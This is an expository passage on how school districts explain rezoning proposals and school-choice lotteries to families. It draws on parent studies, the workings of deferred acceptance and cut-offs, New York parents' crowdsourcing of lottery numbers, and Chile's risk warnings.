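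The charts had mixed success. The researchers showed utilisation on a radar chart, with each school as a point around a circle and three overlapping shapes for full capacity, the district's upper limit of 130%, and actual or projected enrolment. Six of the 12 parents found it confusing or of little value. A Sankey diagram showed the feeder patterns, with bands running from each elementary school to its middle schools and then to the high schools. Most people had not seen one before and needed a moment to read it, but they found it effective. One parent said it showed how schools were "getting chopped up".

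The subject may explain this difference as much as the design. Parents already think about which classmates will move up with their child. None of the 12 parents ranked utilisation first, and six ranked it last, so they had less reason to work out an unfamiliar chart about it.

### Are the data right, and is there time to check them?

One parent recalled that the district had used wrong data about which neighbourhoods went to which school. After that, she said, the community doubted the rest of its figures. Others complained that the district had given one figure for acceptable utilisation and then another, and that it had never set firm criteria for socioeconomic diversity. These parents wanted to check claims such as "this map relieves overcrowding", which they couldn't do if the definition of overcrowding kept changing.

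A clear display doesn't solve this problem. BoundarEase ran on public and purchased data because the district signed its data agreement with the researchers only after the project had ended. The figures that parents praised as clear were therefore not the district's own. A website can make a wrong travel time as easy to read as a right one, so families need to know where a figure came from and whom to tell if it is wrong.

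Checking also takes time. All 16 parents in the first study found the process cumbersome. They described a website that was hard to navigate and often out of date, and one said the district had allowed a week to find the information and vote. A parent in the second study described a meeting of more than 300 people in a school cafeteria, where the district released its new proposals as a printed slide deck and expected people to comment before they left.

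The process took more than a year, and parents were tired of answering surveys. One said she might not respond to a second round. But parents did not have enough time between seeing a proposal and having to give an opinion on it. One suggested leaving BoundarEase open throughout, so that people could try it and talk to a neighbour. Another preferred small sessions where parents could ask questions without worrying about what their neighbours thought. Parents also wanted to know what would happen to the comments they had sent in.

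### Why San Francisco parents called it a lottery

A family in a school-choice system faces a different uncertainty, because it has to rank schools before it knows which will take its child. Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi (2021), in *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World*, studied San Francisco's system, which the school board voted in 2018 to replace. That system matched children to schools, let families rank as many schools as they wanted, and gave priority to some children, including those from areas with low test scores.

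The researchers interviewed 13 parents, recruited through Facebook parenting groups and by email. They also analysed 128 posts by 83 people on the discussion site Reddit, and data on 4,594 kindergarten applications from 2017. The interview sample leaned heavily towards educated families. Of the 12 parents who gave their details, all lived in a household with at least one university degree, and only one reported a low income.

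Even so, none of the 13 felt they clearly understood how the algorithm worked. Parents called it "the lottery", and many thought it was mostly or entirely random. One said it could be "bingo in the background" for all she or anyone else could tell. The name probably reinforced this view, but parents had other reasons for it. Information about the city's 72 elementary programmes was scattered and inconsistent. Other parents gave contradictory advice, some to list as many schools as possible and others to list only two. Some families entered round after round and got the same assignment each time, with no further explanation.

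Robertson and colleagues describe the random part of the procedure as small, since it only breaks ties between children with the same priority. But it probably decided the result for some families. If 100 children with equal priority want the last 20 places at a popular school, who gets in depends largely on their random numbers. A parent who wrongly thought the whole procedure was random may therefore have been right about their own child's result.

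### What are our chances?

Robertson and colleagues conclude that the most relevant thing parents could learn about the algorithm was their chance of getting a particular assignment. They don't report how many parents said so, and the conclusion is partly their own interpretation. But it fits what parents described. One parent said visiting schools was "like a full time job", and a family that knows it has almost no chance at a school can skip the visit. One Reddit user had just learned that their child might not get into the local school, and feared that getting to one further away would be impossible. An estimate of the odds would have been much more useful to that family than a description of the matching procedure.

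Children's odds of getting their first choice seem to have varied widely. In the application data, 96% of children who had priority because they lived in a low-scoring area got their first choice, compared with 58% of other children. Families with this priority ranked 5.5 schools on average, and the others ranked 11.6. Robertson and colleagues think better-off families may have listed more schools to try to game the system. They also suggest that families with priority listed fewer because they were confident of getting a top choice. This seems at least as likely, because a family with a good chance at its favourite school has less need to list a tenth.

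*Allocating Students to Schools* (2025), a review of research on school assignment, finds that families in many settings are often wrong about their chances of admission, as well as about schools' characteristics and the options open to them. An experiment by Corcoran and colleagues shows that families can use better estimates. The researchers gave students at high-poverty middle schools a list of nearby high schools with above-average graduation rates, along with the students' chances of getting in. On average, the students did not apply to schools with higher graduation rates, but they did choose schools more likely to admit them, and fewer ended up at schools with very low graduation rates.

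A district can only estimate these chances, because they depend on what other families rank. It could still publish what happened to applicants with the same priority in earlier years.

### A person who can explain

Robertson and colleagues acknowledged that their San Francisco interviews included too few low-income, Black and Hispanic families. In a follow-up study in Oakland, *Not Another School Resource Map*, Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi (2022) interviewed ten low-income parents and parents of colour, and four "parent advocates" who helped such families enrol. The advocates included a school principal and a district staff member. The researchers had hoped to learn how to improve Oakland's online information, which included a searchable map of schools with statistics on each.

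Several of the parents had enrolled their child at the nearest school before finding out that they could choose one. Others had questions that statistics couldn't answer. One mother compared test scores by race to find a school that would suit her daughter, but she needed to know whether the school would help a child who turned out to be behind. A Black mother wanted a school with good resources where her child would not be the only Black student. Four interviewees said that an elementary teacher had treated their child badly, so safety was a practical question for them. School tours could have helped, but the principal had seen guides miss or dodge parents' questions about whether children like theirs would be safe and welcome.

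Unlike a website, the advocates got to know each family before suggesting schools. One offered at least five suitable schools and let the parents rank them. Another, who worked with newly arrived refugees, found that they wanted a couple of options from somebody they trusted. He dreaded proposals for another map or resource guide, which he called "the last thing we need". He also arranged immunisations, free school meals and bus tickets, because a family without stable housing may have more urgent problems than comparing schools.

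The study may overstate how many families need this kind of help. Only three of the 14 interviewees came from an online recruitment survey, and the researchers found many of the parents through advocates, so the sample favoured people who had sought and received personal support. Simple written information also appears more useful in experiments than in these interviews. Robertson and colleagues cite several experiments in which low-income or non-English-speaking families who received information about high-scoring schools became more likely to apply to one. In an experiment by Hastings and Weinstein, this worked better when there was such a school close to home. A short list seems to help families who have a realistic alternative and mainly lack the facts much more than it helps families who can't get to the school or don't trust the sender.

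A family facing a rezoning has a simpler task because it doesn't have to compare more than 80 schools. The family may be able to answer its first question with an address lookup, without an adviser. But it may still want someone to explain what the change means for a child with special needs. Even the well-connected parents in the BoundarEase studies relied on people they knew. One parent who worked full-time said that without her parent-teacher association she wouldn't have known half of what was going on.

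### Do people outside schools ask for the same things?

In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) asked 24 participants to decide whether to adopt an algorithmic system. Participants first had half an hour to ask a researcher whatever they wanted about it. Half of them considered a program, never put into use, that would have scored Austrian job-seekers on their chances of finding work to help employment counsellors decide what support to offer. The other half considered a wristband that detects falls among older people. The participants included job-seekers and retired people, as well as counsellors and care workers who would have used the systems in their jobs.

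Participants asked 187 questions about the systems' specifications, more than in any other category. But many of the technical questions came only in the second 15 minutes, after the researchers had given participants a list of questions compiled from AI practitioners. No one asked about reliability, for example, until they had seen the list. Counting questions can therefore exaggerate how much people want to know about technical details.

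Participants did ask one kind of technical question mostly without prompting. They wanted to know which facts about a person the job-seeker program used, how much each fact counted and why it was included. They asked 31 such questions, 28 of them about that program. A few of the BoundarEase parents asked the equivalent questions about rezoning, which concern the goals, the weights and the reasons for them.

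Participants also asked 18 questions about why anyone wanted the system, again mostly about the job-seeker program. Those who saw high risks tended to ask about intentions, and those who saw low risks about how the system worked in practice. The comparison is largely between two very different systems, so people's distrust of the public agency involved may have mattered as much as risk. Either way, a school district should expect questions about its motives. In the BoundarEase interviews, one parent said that the district did whatever wealthy people wanted, and another complained of secret meetings.

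Asking questions did not reliably make people feel better informed. Four participants rated their understanding higher afterwards and six rated it lower, including one who said the conversation had made them realise how little they understood. Nine became more confident in their decision. Some felt that something was missing but couldn't say what, which is a reason not to rely only on a page that answers the questions people ask. Others wanted to rely on someone else's judgement. One job-seeker began by asking whether the researcher would have voted for the system.

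People who want to challenge a decision have further needs. For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes, asking them to imagine being flagged by a scoring system that Amsterdam had designed to find illegal holiday rentals. Interviewees wanted information that would help them understand the decision and put the situation right. They also wanted to discuss it with the officials in control and with outside advisers, get support from others in the same position, and know who was responsible. An accused landlord has a stronger reason to examine the evidence than a parent affected by rezoning, but both need to find out which official can change the result.

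Advisers have similar priorities. In *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*, Schmude, Pahr and colleagues (2026) worked with social counsellors to design a tool for understanding and challenging a welfare-fraud detection system. The counsellors most wanted information about the procedure and ways to explore the system's predictions. They wanted explanations to be short, easy to understand and sensitive to how bad news might affect a client.

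Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues, in *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, found a similar need for continuing help among people seeking free land and housing in rural India and affordable housing in US cities. They call open-ended support through the process "accompaniment", a term borrowed from global health. They suggest that a system should ask applicants whether they want someone to contact them, since a phone number on a letter leaves all the effort to the applicant. An explanation could also point out which information the person should reframe or put in context for an appeal.

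### The needs and who expressed them

| What people need to know or have | Evidence | Who expressed it |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to my address or my child | Eight of 16 struggled with the district's map; all 12 found an address-based site clearer | Mostly active parents from better-off areas (Overney and colleagues) |
| What happens to others, and how large the burden is | Five of 16 wanted the wider picture; one parent showed how a percentage could hide a 30-minute increase | The same group of parents |
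| How goals or personal facts produced the result | Individual parents asked about the map; 31 questions about the facts a system uses | Rezoning parents; mainly job-seekers and counsellors (Schmude and colleagues) |
| Whether the data are right and the definitions fixed | Reports of wrong neighbourhood data and changing utilisation limits | Individual rezoning parents |
| Time to digest a proposal | Accounts of a one-week deadline and of slides handed out at the meeting where comments were due | Rezoning parents, including working-group members |
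| The chance of a given assignment | Researchers' conclusion from interviews and posts; an experiment in which students used such estimates | Mostly highly educated San Francisco parents (Robertson and colleagues) |
| Why the system exists and who is responsible | 18 questions about intention; requests for clear responsibility | Mainly job-seekers and counsellors; people who had rented out homes (Yurrita and colleagues) |
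| How to correct or challenge a decision | Interviews about an imagined fraud flag; design work on a welfare-fraud system | People who had rented out homes; social counsellors (Schmude and colleagues) |
| A trusted person to explain and help | Interviews with ten parents and four advocates; fieldwork on land and housing | Low-income parents and parents of colour in Oakland (Robertson and colleagues); housing and land applicants (Karusala and colleagues) |

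## How can a school lottery or matching result be explained to a family?

Even when a school-matching procedure follows its rules exactly, a child can end up at a less popular school than a neighbour with a worse lottery number. Parents who notice this may suspect a mistake or a favour, or may decide that the whole process is random, as many San Francisco parents told Robertson and colleagues.

Suppose schools A, B and C have one place each. Ida has lottery number 1, Jon has 2 and Kim has 3, and lower numbers are better. Kim has a sibling at A, where siblings come ahead of everyone else. Ida and Kim both rank the schools A, B, C, while Jon ranks them B, A, C. Deferred acceptance then works like this:

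1. The program tries each child at their first choice. Ida and Kim both want A. Kim has sibling priority, so the program holds A for Kim and turns Ida away. It holds B for Jon.
2. The program tries Ida at her second choice, B. Neither she nor Jon has priority there, so their lottery numbers decide. Ida's is better, so she takes B and Jon loses it.
3. The program tries Jon at his second choice, A, where Kim's priority beats his better number.
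4. The program tries Jon at C, which is free. Every child now has a school, so the held places become final.

Kim gets A, Ida gets B and Jon gets C. The acceptance is "deferred" because no place is final until the end, so Jon could hold B for one round and then lose it. For the same reason, trying for A first did not hurt Ida's chances at B. New York City Public Schools' *The Match* explains this clearly to parents: if the first choice is not possible, the system tries the second "as if it were your first".

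### What Jon's family needs to hear

Jon's result depended on two other children. Kim's sibling priority pushed Ida out of A, and Ida then pushed Jon out of B. If Kim had not had a sibling at A, Ida would have got A, Jon would have got B and Kim would have got C. A district can't explain this in a letter without revealing other families' circumstances and choices, and in a large city the chain could involve hundreds of children.

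Cut-offs make a much shorter explanation possible. A school's cut-off is the lowest priority or worst lottery number that still won a place there. The letter could read:

> Jon has a place at School C, his third choice. At School B, his first choice, no applicant had priority, so places went in order of lottery number. The last number to get a place was 1, and Jon's number is 2. School A, his second choice, gave its only place to a child with a brother or sister at the school, because siblings come first there whatever their lottery number. Listing the schools in a different order would not have got Jon into A or B.

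This explanation uses only information about Jon and the schools, and his family can compare his number with the cut-off. With one place per school, a cut-off reveals a particular child's number, but this is much less of a worry at a school with 100 places. If the parents think siblings shouldn't come first, they can now see that their complaint is about the rule, not the lottery.

The explanation works because deferred acceptance produces a stable match, in which no child misses out on a preferred school that has an empty place or admits someone with a weaker claim. *Verifiable affirmative action in school admissions* (2025) notes that a match is stable exactly when every student gets their favourite among the schools whose cut-offs they meet. A district therefore needs only the cut-offs of the schools the family ranked above the child's assigned school to explain the result.

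### The whole procedure and one family's options

Cities usually explain deferred acceptance by describing the rounds, as in the numbered list above. That description makes it hard to see how a family should rank schools. Deferred acceptance is strategyproof for families that can list every school they want, meaning that they can't get a better result by listing schools out of their true order of preference. But proving this from the description of the rounds takes some mathematics. After reading it, Jon's parents might wrongly conclude that he should have put A first, or that he wasted his first choice on a school he couldn't get.

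Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas (2022), in *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms*, propose describing the procedure to one applicant at a time, in two steps. The program first uses everyone else's rankings, together with the priorities and lottery numbers, to work out which schools this child could get, called the child's menu. It then gives the child whichever school on the menu the family ranked highest. With this description, one sentence can explain why it is safe to rank schools honestly: a family's ranking can't change its menu, and an honest ranking gets it its favorite school on the menu.

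To find Jon's menu, the program leaves him out and runs the procedure in reverse, so that schools make offers to children in priority order. A offers its place to Kim, and B and C both offer theirs to Ida. Ida prefers B, so C makes its offer to Kim instead. Kim prefers A, so C stays empty. Jon's menu is every school that is still empty or where he has higher priority than the child holding the place. Kim has higher priority than Jon at A, and Ida does at B, so his menu contains only C, and he could not have got into A or B however he ranked the schools.

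The same calculation for Kim gives a menu of A and C, even though Kim's number is 3 and the cut-off at C was 2. If Kim had listed C first, Ida would have got A, Jon would have kept B, and C would have been free for Kim. Cut-offs reliably explain why a child missed a school they ranked above the one they got, but a district shouldn't use them to tell a family which of its lower choices it could have had.

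Gonczarowski and colleagues prove that no small change to the usual description of deferred acceptance can make it both work out everyone's match and show a family its menu along the way. A procedure that did both while still working down the applicants' lists from the top would need to track about as much information as a separate tentative match for every applicant. A district that wants to explain both the match and the menu probably has to write two explanations.

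### Can people learn that honest ranking is safe?

*Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants* (Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues, 2024) tested these descriptions on 542 people, 287 of them at Cornell University and the rest online. Each participant read one of five descriptions and completed training exercises on it. They then played ten rounds of deferred acceptance, in which they ranked four prizes worth different amounts of money and competed for them with three computerised players. Afterwards, they answered 18 questions testing whether they understood that honest ranking was safe.

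| What participants learned | Average test score | Rounds ranked honestly |
|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing (control group) | 54% | 48% |
| How to calculate the match in the usual way | 56% | 56% |
| How to calculate their menu and their prize | 58% | 50% |
| A textbook-style statement that honest ranking is safe | 62% | 53% |
| That a menu exists and their ranking can't affect it | 71% | 59% |

Of the group trained in the usual procedure, 76% calculated a whole match correctly on their first attempt, but the training taught them almost nothing about how to rank. More than half of them got all five practical questions wrong, such as whether they might sometimes need to put the most valuable prize second. The control group did about as badly. Many people seem to have firmly but mistakenly believed that they should adjust their ranking to take account of their priorities.

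People given the short menu description scored highest on the test, but the description had much less effect on how they ranked. They ranked honestly in only 59% of rounds, three percentage points more than the group that learned the usual procedure. Most people who scored above roughly 75–80% on the test ranked honestly in 80–100% of rounds, while those who scored lower did so about half the time, so partial understanding didn't seem to help. Understanding may cause honest ranking, but the people who understood best could also have differed in other ways.

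A school district would probably improve understanding less than the experiment did. Participants spent a median of 35 to 53 minutes on the session, depending on their group, and earned money for correct answers, while a parent might spend five minutes on a web page. The researchers never told participants how to rank, because they wanted to measure understanding rather than obedience. But a district can advise parents to list schools in their true order of preference, as New York does, and use the menu to explain why.

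### Can a family check that the rules were followed?

Jon's letter is reassuring only if the cut-offs in it are true. Hakimov and Raghavan, in *Improving Transparency and Verifiability in School Admissions*, distinguish a family's doubt about whether the authority calculated their child's match correctly from doubt about whether it used the promised procedure at all. They show that the authority can settle the first doubt either by publishing cut-offs or by having applicants name one school at a time and learn the result before naming another. Settling the second doubt requires both measures. A laboratory experiment strongly supported these solutions, but most cities collect a complete ranking at once, so in practice they can offer only the cut-offs.

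A family can check that its result is consistent with the published cut-offs, but this doesn't show that the cut-offs themselves are correct. *Structural Complexities of Matching Mechanisms* (2022) gives an extreme example in which an authority posts cut-offs so strict that nobody gets in anywhere. Each family that compared its number with the cut-offs would still find its rejection consistent with them. Publishing the number of places and offers at each school alongside its cut-off would reveal this.

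Other departures from the rules are harder to spot. Suppose Lee prefers school X but has sibling priority at Y, while Mia prefers Y but has sibling priority at X. Deferred acceptance gives both children their first choice, since they don't compete for the same place. Now suppose a faulty program sends Lee to Y and Mia to X. Lee's parents see that a child with priority took the place at X, and assume that the child wanted it. Mia's parents draw the same conclusion about Y. The families will discover the error only if they talk to each other.

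Möller (2026), in *Transparent matching mechanisms*, shows that an authority that announces deferred acceptance can use a different procedure undetected only if that procedure always produces a stable match. Families can detect when a place goes to someone with a weaker claim, but not necessarily when everyone gets a worse match than they could have had. Deferred acceptance is fully checkable only when it amounts to children choosing in a single fixed order. This happens if every school uses the same lottery numbers and nobody has priority, so sibling priority, though easy to defend, makes the match harder to check.

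*Credibility in school choice* (2026) takes a more favorable view of the authority's motives. It ignores departures from the announced procedure that make some students worse off and none better off, since an authority that cares about students would have no reason to choose them. By that standard, deferred acceptance is credible when students can observe the full match. I would not rely too heavily on this result in practice, because school districts can also make such departures by mistake.

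In 2020, Boston's school district wrongly rejected dozens of students from its most prestigious exam schools. According to Möller, a tutor uncovered the error after noticing that a student's grades didn't match the official admissions score. A similar error appeared in 2023, despite an external audit in between. Families can catch mistakes in their own records if the district lets them see those records. But in Chicago, it took an independent audit to find that some applicants had received privileged treatment.

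### How New York parents decoded the lottery

New York City matches students to middle and high schools by deferred acceptance. Lottery numbers began to matter much more in 2021, after the pandemic disrupted grades and tests. Parents asked to see their children's numbers, and the education department refused. Marian, a computer scientist who worked with the parents, reports in *Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability through Crowdsourcing* (2023) that the department told them the numbers were long strings of digits and letters that they wouldn't understand. Parents filed requests under the state's freedom of information law, and the department began releasing numbers by email after the spring 2021 match. In 2022 it put them on the admissions website a week before applications were due.

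Each lottery number has 32 characters, but a family needs only the first one or two to estimate its position. Each character is one of 16 symbols, ordered from 0 to 9 and then from a to f, and the system sorts the numbers from left to right. A number beginning with 0 is in the best sixteenth, and one beginning with f is in the worst. The first two characters give a more exact position. In b5, for example, b stands for 11, so the pair's value is 11 × 16 + 5 = 181. Of the 256 possible pairs, 181 come before b5, so about 71% of numbers are better than one that starts with b5.

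The department objected that it couldn't rank a lottery number until it knew who had applied. This is true but makes little practical difference. Marian simulated a school with 600 applicants and looked at numbers starting with 3a, which should be around the 23rd percentile. In 80% of the simulations, they fell between the 21st and 25th percentiles.

A family still can't tell from a percentile whether it will get into a particular school. Parents also needed the cut-offs, but the department turned down a request for them, saying it would have to write new code to compile them. So Marian asked parents to pool their results in an anonymous survey. They entered the first two characters of their child's number, their priority group, the school they got and the schools they had ranked above it. If a child whose number began with 4c got into a school and a child with the same priority whose number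 began with 52 didn't, the cut-off must lie between the two.

The survey exposed several things that the official information had hidden:

- Beacon High School, one of the most popular in the city, required an assessment. Even applicants with a perfect score needed a lottery number starting with 6 or lower.
- Another selective school gave everyone who submitted an essay full marks, so the lottery decided among them.
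- Hundreds of students applied to a third school, NEST+m, although it had almost no places for their priority group. Fewer than six of them got in.

Parents also found that the department had broken one of its own rules. It had promised a new random number for each waitlist, but parents who compared their children's waitlist positions suspected that it had reused the old numbers. No family could have established this alone. In July 2022 the department confirmed that it had reused numbers at some schools, which meant that children with bad numbers were disadvantaged twice.

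Pooling results among parents has serious limits as a substitute for official disclosure. The high school survey had 136 responses in 2021 and 647 by May 2023, in a system with more than 70,000 applicants a year, and it covered about a quarter of the high schools. Only 7–9% of respondents were from low-income families, compared with about 72% of applicants, so the cut-offs were useful mainly to families like those who had responded. Parents were still pooling results in 2025, through a form called *2025 NYC HS Admission Lottery Results*.

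Marian had suggested that the city name the standard software function that generates the lottery numbers, and New York City Public Schools' *Random Numbers in Admissions* now prints the relevant lines of code. They show that the function receives no information about the student. This addresses the common suspicion that the long lottery number encodes a child's race or neighbourhood, although parents still have to trust that the city runs this code.

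### Do warnings about admission chances change what families do?

A family does best to rank schools in its true order of preference, but it also has to decide how many to list. A family that lists only three very popular schools may get none of them, even if it ranks them honestly. *Smart Matching Platforms and Heterogeneous Beliefs in Centralized School Choice* (Arteaga, Kapor and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem in Chile, which uses deferred acceptance nationally.

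In a 2020 survey of 48,929 applicants, those who hadn't added more schools most often said they were confident of getting one already on their list. But applicants with any real risk of getting no school estimated their chances of getting a place at 76% on average, while the true average was 44%. Those with almost no chance still put theirs at nearly 70%.

Chile's education ministry had already seen signs of this overconfidence, and from 2017 it warned applicants with risky lists before the deadline. When a family clicked "submit", the system estimated the risk that it would get none of its schools by simulating the match 500 times, using applications from the previous year or those already received. If the risk was above 30%, a message explained that too many families were applying to the same schools and suggested adding more schools. The family could still submit the list unchanged.

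Arteaga and colleagues measured the effect by comparing about 41,500 applicants whose risk of getting no school was just above or just below 30%. The two groups were otherwise very similar, but only those above 30% saw the warning. It led 21.6% of them to add at least one school, which cut their risk by 15.5 percentage points on average, or 58%. Averaged over everyone who saw the warning, including the majority who ignored it, the reduction was 3.3 points.

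The families who responded almost always added schools and rarely dropped any. Their children also ended up at schools that did somewhat more to raise test scores. In New Haven, Connecticut, a similar emailed warning with a link to a simulator led 13.8% of applicants near the cutoff to lengthen their lists, and their risk fell by 42%.

The information about risk seems to have made the difference, because in both places, randomly assigned messages that encouraged families to add schools without mentioning their risk had no effect. One of the researchers founded the organisation that ran the Chilean warnings, so independent replications would be useful. However, the comparison around the 30% line is a strong design, and the results were similar from year to year.

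Chile also had many spare places, with an average of 42% of those in an applicant's area still empty after the first round. Most of the extra placements were at schools with places to spare, so few other children lost out. Where places are scarce, better information may help one family get a place that another child would otherwise have had.

### Should families see their lottery number before they apply?

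*Making school choice lotteries transparent* (2025) argues that families should be told their lottery numbers before they choose schools, at least where they can list only a few. A child with a bad number can then avoid wasting choices on schools that are out of reach. The paper supports this with two simple models and laboratory experiments.

Naghizadeh and Wang (2026), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Information*, show that disclosure can also backfire. Suppose Ana and Ben can each apply to only one of two schools, X and Y, with one place each. Ana values X at 51 and Y at 49, Ben values X at 90 and Y at 10, and each knows the other's preferences. If their lottery numbers are hidden, Ana won't risk a coin toss for X when she can have Y for certain. She applies to Y, Ben gets X, and the total value is 139. If the numbers are public and Ana's is better, she takes X and gains 2 points, while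 Ben has to settle for Y and loses 80, so the total falls to 61. Ana's number will be better half the time, so disclosure lowers the average total from 139 to 100.

In their model, whether disclosure helps or hurts depends on how much families' preferences differ. Partial information can leave fewer students matched than either full disclosure or none. In practice, a family that can't interpret a 32-character string has, in effect, only partial information. The proofs cover only the case where each family lists one school, although simulations suggest the same can happen with longer lists. Nobody has yet shown whether the benefit or the harm is larger in a real city.

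Cities differ on whether and when they show applicants their lottery numbers. According to *Priority Transparency, Admission Chances, and Information Acquisition in School Choice* (2026), Toronto replaced selective admission to its specialised programmes with lotteries but did not disclose the numbers, so applicants' chances became harder to predict. New York still shows middle and high school applicants their numbers once they start an application. But in December 2025, Szarf reported in *Alert! Update in Application Process for 3-K Prek and K* that families applying for preschool and kindergarten would no longer see their number until after the deadline.

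The city says this ensures that each child gets only one number. The concern is reasonable, because in 2022 parents found they could get a new number by cancelling an application and starting again. But fixing the number when a family first applies would solve the problem without hiding the number. The city also points out that these families can list as many schools as they like. That makes a bad number matter less, but it doesn't help parents decide which schools are worth visiting.

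High school applicants get more help. In autumn 2024, New York launched a tool that shows each student's chance of an offer from most programmes (Chalkbeat, 2024). New York City Public Schools' *Chances of an Offer* explains that economists re-ran the previous year's match 1,000 times with small changes, and that the estimate accounts for the student's priorities and lottery number. "High" means a 99% chance, "low" means 1%, and "medium" means that about half of such students should get an offer.

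This spares parents from decoding anything and gives them something close to what San Francisco parents lacked. But the tool rates each programme separately, whereas the Chilean warning gave families the risk that their child would get no place from the whole list. A New York parent looking at four "lows" and two "mediums" has to guess that risk. The city could use the same 1,000 re-runs to estimate it and warn the family before it submits the list.

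## Do shared terms and visible next steps make a decision seem more legitimate?

A shared vocabulary for a school rezoning is a short, fixed list of goals that a district uses to describe every proposal, report its effects and sort the comments it receives. With this list, a parent can compare a March draft with a May draft goal by goal. Without it, staff may defend the March draft for shortening bus rides and the May draft for relieving a crowded school, and few people will notice that bus rides have got longer again.

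BoundarEase used the board's four goals (diversity, distance, feeder patterns and utilisation) in this way. Eleven of the 12 parents who tried the site told Overney and colleagues that it linked a map to the goals more clearly than the district's own process did. One said that if these goals were going to drive the district's decisions, it was good to see how it was meeting them.

This result is about clarity, and a parent can understand how a map serves four goals and still think the board had no right to adopt it. The site also introduced an address lookup, shorter text and new charts, so the result can't be attributed to the list of goals alone. Parents' views of the district remained mixed. One took the district's interest in the site as a sign that it wanted people to understand the plans and comment on them. Another said the district pretended to listen and then did its own thing.

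### Why a goal needs a measure and a threshold

Even with the goals named, some parents complained that the district had no set criteria for diversity and "kept moving where the line was" for utilisation, and one asked how the goals had shaped the map.

The district did have a diversity target. Board policy divided students into low, medium and high socioeconomic status, each about a third of the district, and called for every school to be as close to that mix as possible. But "close" can be measured in different ways. Suppose one map gives a school 45% low-status, 30% medium-status and 25% high-status students, and another gives it 38%, 45% and 17%. If the district counts only low-status students, the second map is closer, because its share is 5 percentage points from a third and the first map's is 12 points away. If the district adds up the gaps for all three groups, the first map is closer,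 with a total of 23 points against 33. Staff who haven't chosen a measure in advance can truthfully say that either map is more diverse.

Even with an agreed measure, a district has to say at what level a school counts as overcrowded. A school with 1,500 places and 1,875 students is at 125% of its capacity. It is overcrowded if the limit is 120% but not if the limit is 130%, so a district could stop counting it as overcrowded by raising the limit, without moving any students. There may be a good reason for the change, such as a delivery of mobile classrooms. If the district doesn't give the reason, parents who remember the old limit are likely to conclude that staff chose the new one to suit the map. The parent who complained about the moving line added that "you can make the data say whatever you want".

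Naming a goal without a measure and a threshold can lower trust, because it encourages parents to hold the district to a promise without giving them a fair way to tell whether the district has kept it. Only a few parents in one bitter dispute described this, so it is not known how often it happens.

Better definitions would not satisfy the parent who asked how the goals had shaped the map. A map can advance a goal that played no part in its design. Winston-Salem's distance-only run, for example, also made the elementary schools slightly less segregated. A district could list that under "diversity" as an effect of the map, but not as a reason for it. To show how its goals shaped the map, the district would also have to publish the weight it gave each one.

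### Concerns that do not fit the list

The Wake County Public School System in North Carolina presents its enrolment plans in terms of four goals. In September 2026 it proposed changes that could affect at least 13 schools from the 2027–28 school year, according to ABC11's *Wake County Public School System proposes enrollment changes across the district* (2026). The following month, staff presented the public's feedback to the school board in the *WCPSS 2027-2028 School Enrollment Plan Feedback Review* (2026), which set out the four goals from board policy.

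| Goal | Definition, in short | Could a parent check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Student achievement | The mix of students at each school gives everyone the best opportunity to succeed | Not without knowing which mix counts as best |
| Stability | Reassigned students about to enter 5th, 8th or 12th grade may stay at least one more year, and so may their siblings | Yes |
| Proximity | A student's assigned school is within a reasonable distance of home | Only if the district says what is reasonable |
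| Operational efficiency | Assignments make the best use of buildings and transport | Only with a measure for each |

Each definition begins "to the extent practicable", so even the stability rule allows exceptions. The policy also allows target ranges "where appropriate", and a range for proximity would help most families. It could be as simple as Winston-Salem's rule that no student's drive could more than double.

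A fixed list can also leave out something that families care about a lot. When Wake released its previous plan in October 2025, its senior director for student assignment said that "cohort continuity is a big issue for families across the district" (Athans, 2025, *Wake releases new School Enrollment Plan to address 'crowding schools'*). Cohort continuity, which means that children move up to the next school with their classmates, is not among Wake's four goals. The closest goal is stability, but as defined it lets some children finish at their current school and doesn't keep a class together afterwards. In the BoundarEase district, the same concern would come under feeder patterns, which ten of the 12 parents ranked first or second.

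The gap matters once staff start sorting comments. If a mother writes that her son will lose all his friends in sixth grade, they might file her comment under stability. The district could then report that it had protected stability by letting eighth-graders stay, which would seem to answer her comment without addressing her concern. Overney and colleagues warn that structured feedback can lead officials to oversimplify or disregard less popular opinions, and in Wake the list could obscure even a popular one.

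One safeguard is a category for comments that fit none of the listed goals, with its own count. If hundreds of those comments make the same point, the board has a reason to reconsider its list. It should probably do so between rezonings, because adding a goal partway through would look like changing the rules again. One parent in the BoundarEase interviews suggested a simpler step, starting the survey by asking people whether they agreed with the four goals at all.

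Fort Bend ISD, a school district in Texas, has used its policy principles to organise feedback on a plan. In January 2026 it surveyed parents, staff and other residents about draft boundaries that would close or consolidate seven elementary schools. Its *Long-Range Boundary Planning Survey Dashboard* (2026) lets anyone see how much support the draft had, how respondents prioritised the principles, the main advantages and concerns, and the kinds of help people wanted. Reporting concerns separately from the principles makes it easier for the public to notice when the two don't match.

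A district could combine the two approaches by describing each plan and the public's response to it in the same terms. Residents could then see how much each plan advanced the goals they had ranked highest. The Wake and Fort Bend examples show that an ordinary district can do this, but they don't show whether it makes families more willing to accept a plan.

### What happens to a comment?

Six of the 16 parents in the first BoundarEase study felt the district wasn't hearing them. One said emails were "being sent into a void". Another called the surveys a "black box", because people couldn't tell how their answers had affected the decision.

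In response to the silence, one parent said they wouldn't bother to fill in surveys any more, and pointed out that this made the feedback less equitable. A few others emailed and texted the director of student assignment every day. A district that doesn't say what it does with comments may hear mostly from people with the time and confidence to keep asking.

BoundarEase didn't show parents what would happen next either. After rating a map and writing their comments, they reached a page that only thanked them. One parent said people had been putting their "heart and soul" into the process without knowing what would follow. She wanted the district to explain on that page that it was compiling the responses and would come back to the community within a stated number of weeks.

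Some districts already give this kind of information. In October 2026, after a school board vote on a new assignment system, San Francisco's school district told families that the vote set a direction and was not the final policy. It said that the final vote would be on April 13, 2027, that nothing would change for current families, and that the new system would start with students enrolling in 2028–29 (SFUSD, 2026). Parents with a child already in school can stop reading once they learn that nothing will change for current families.

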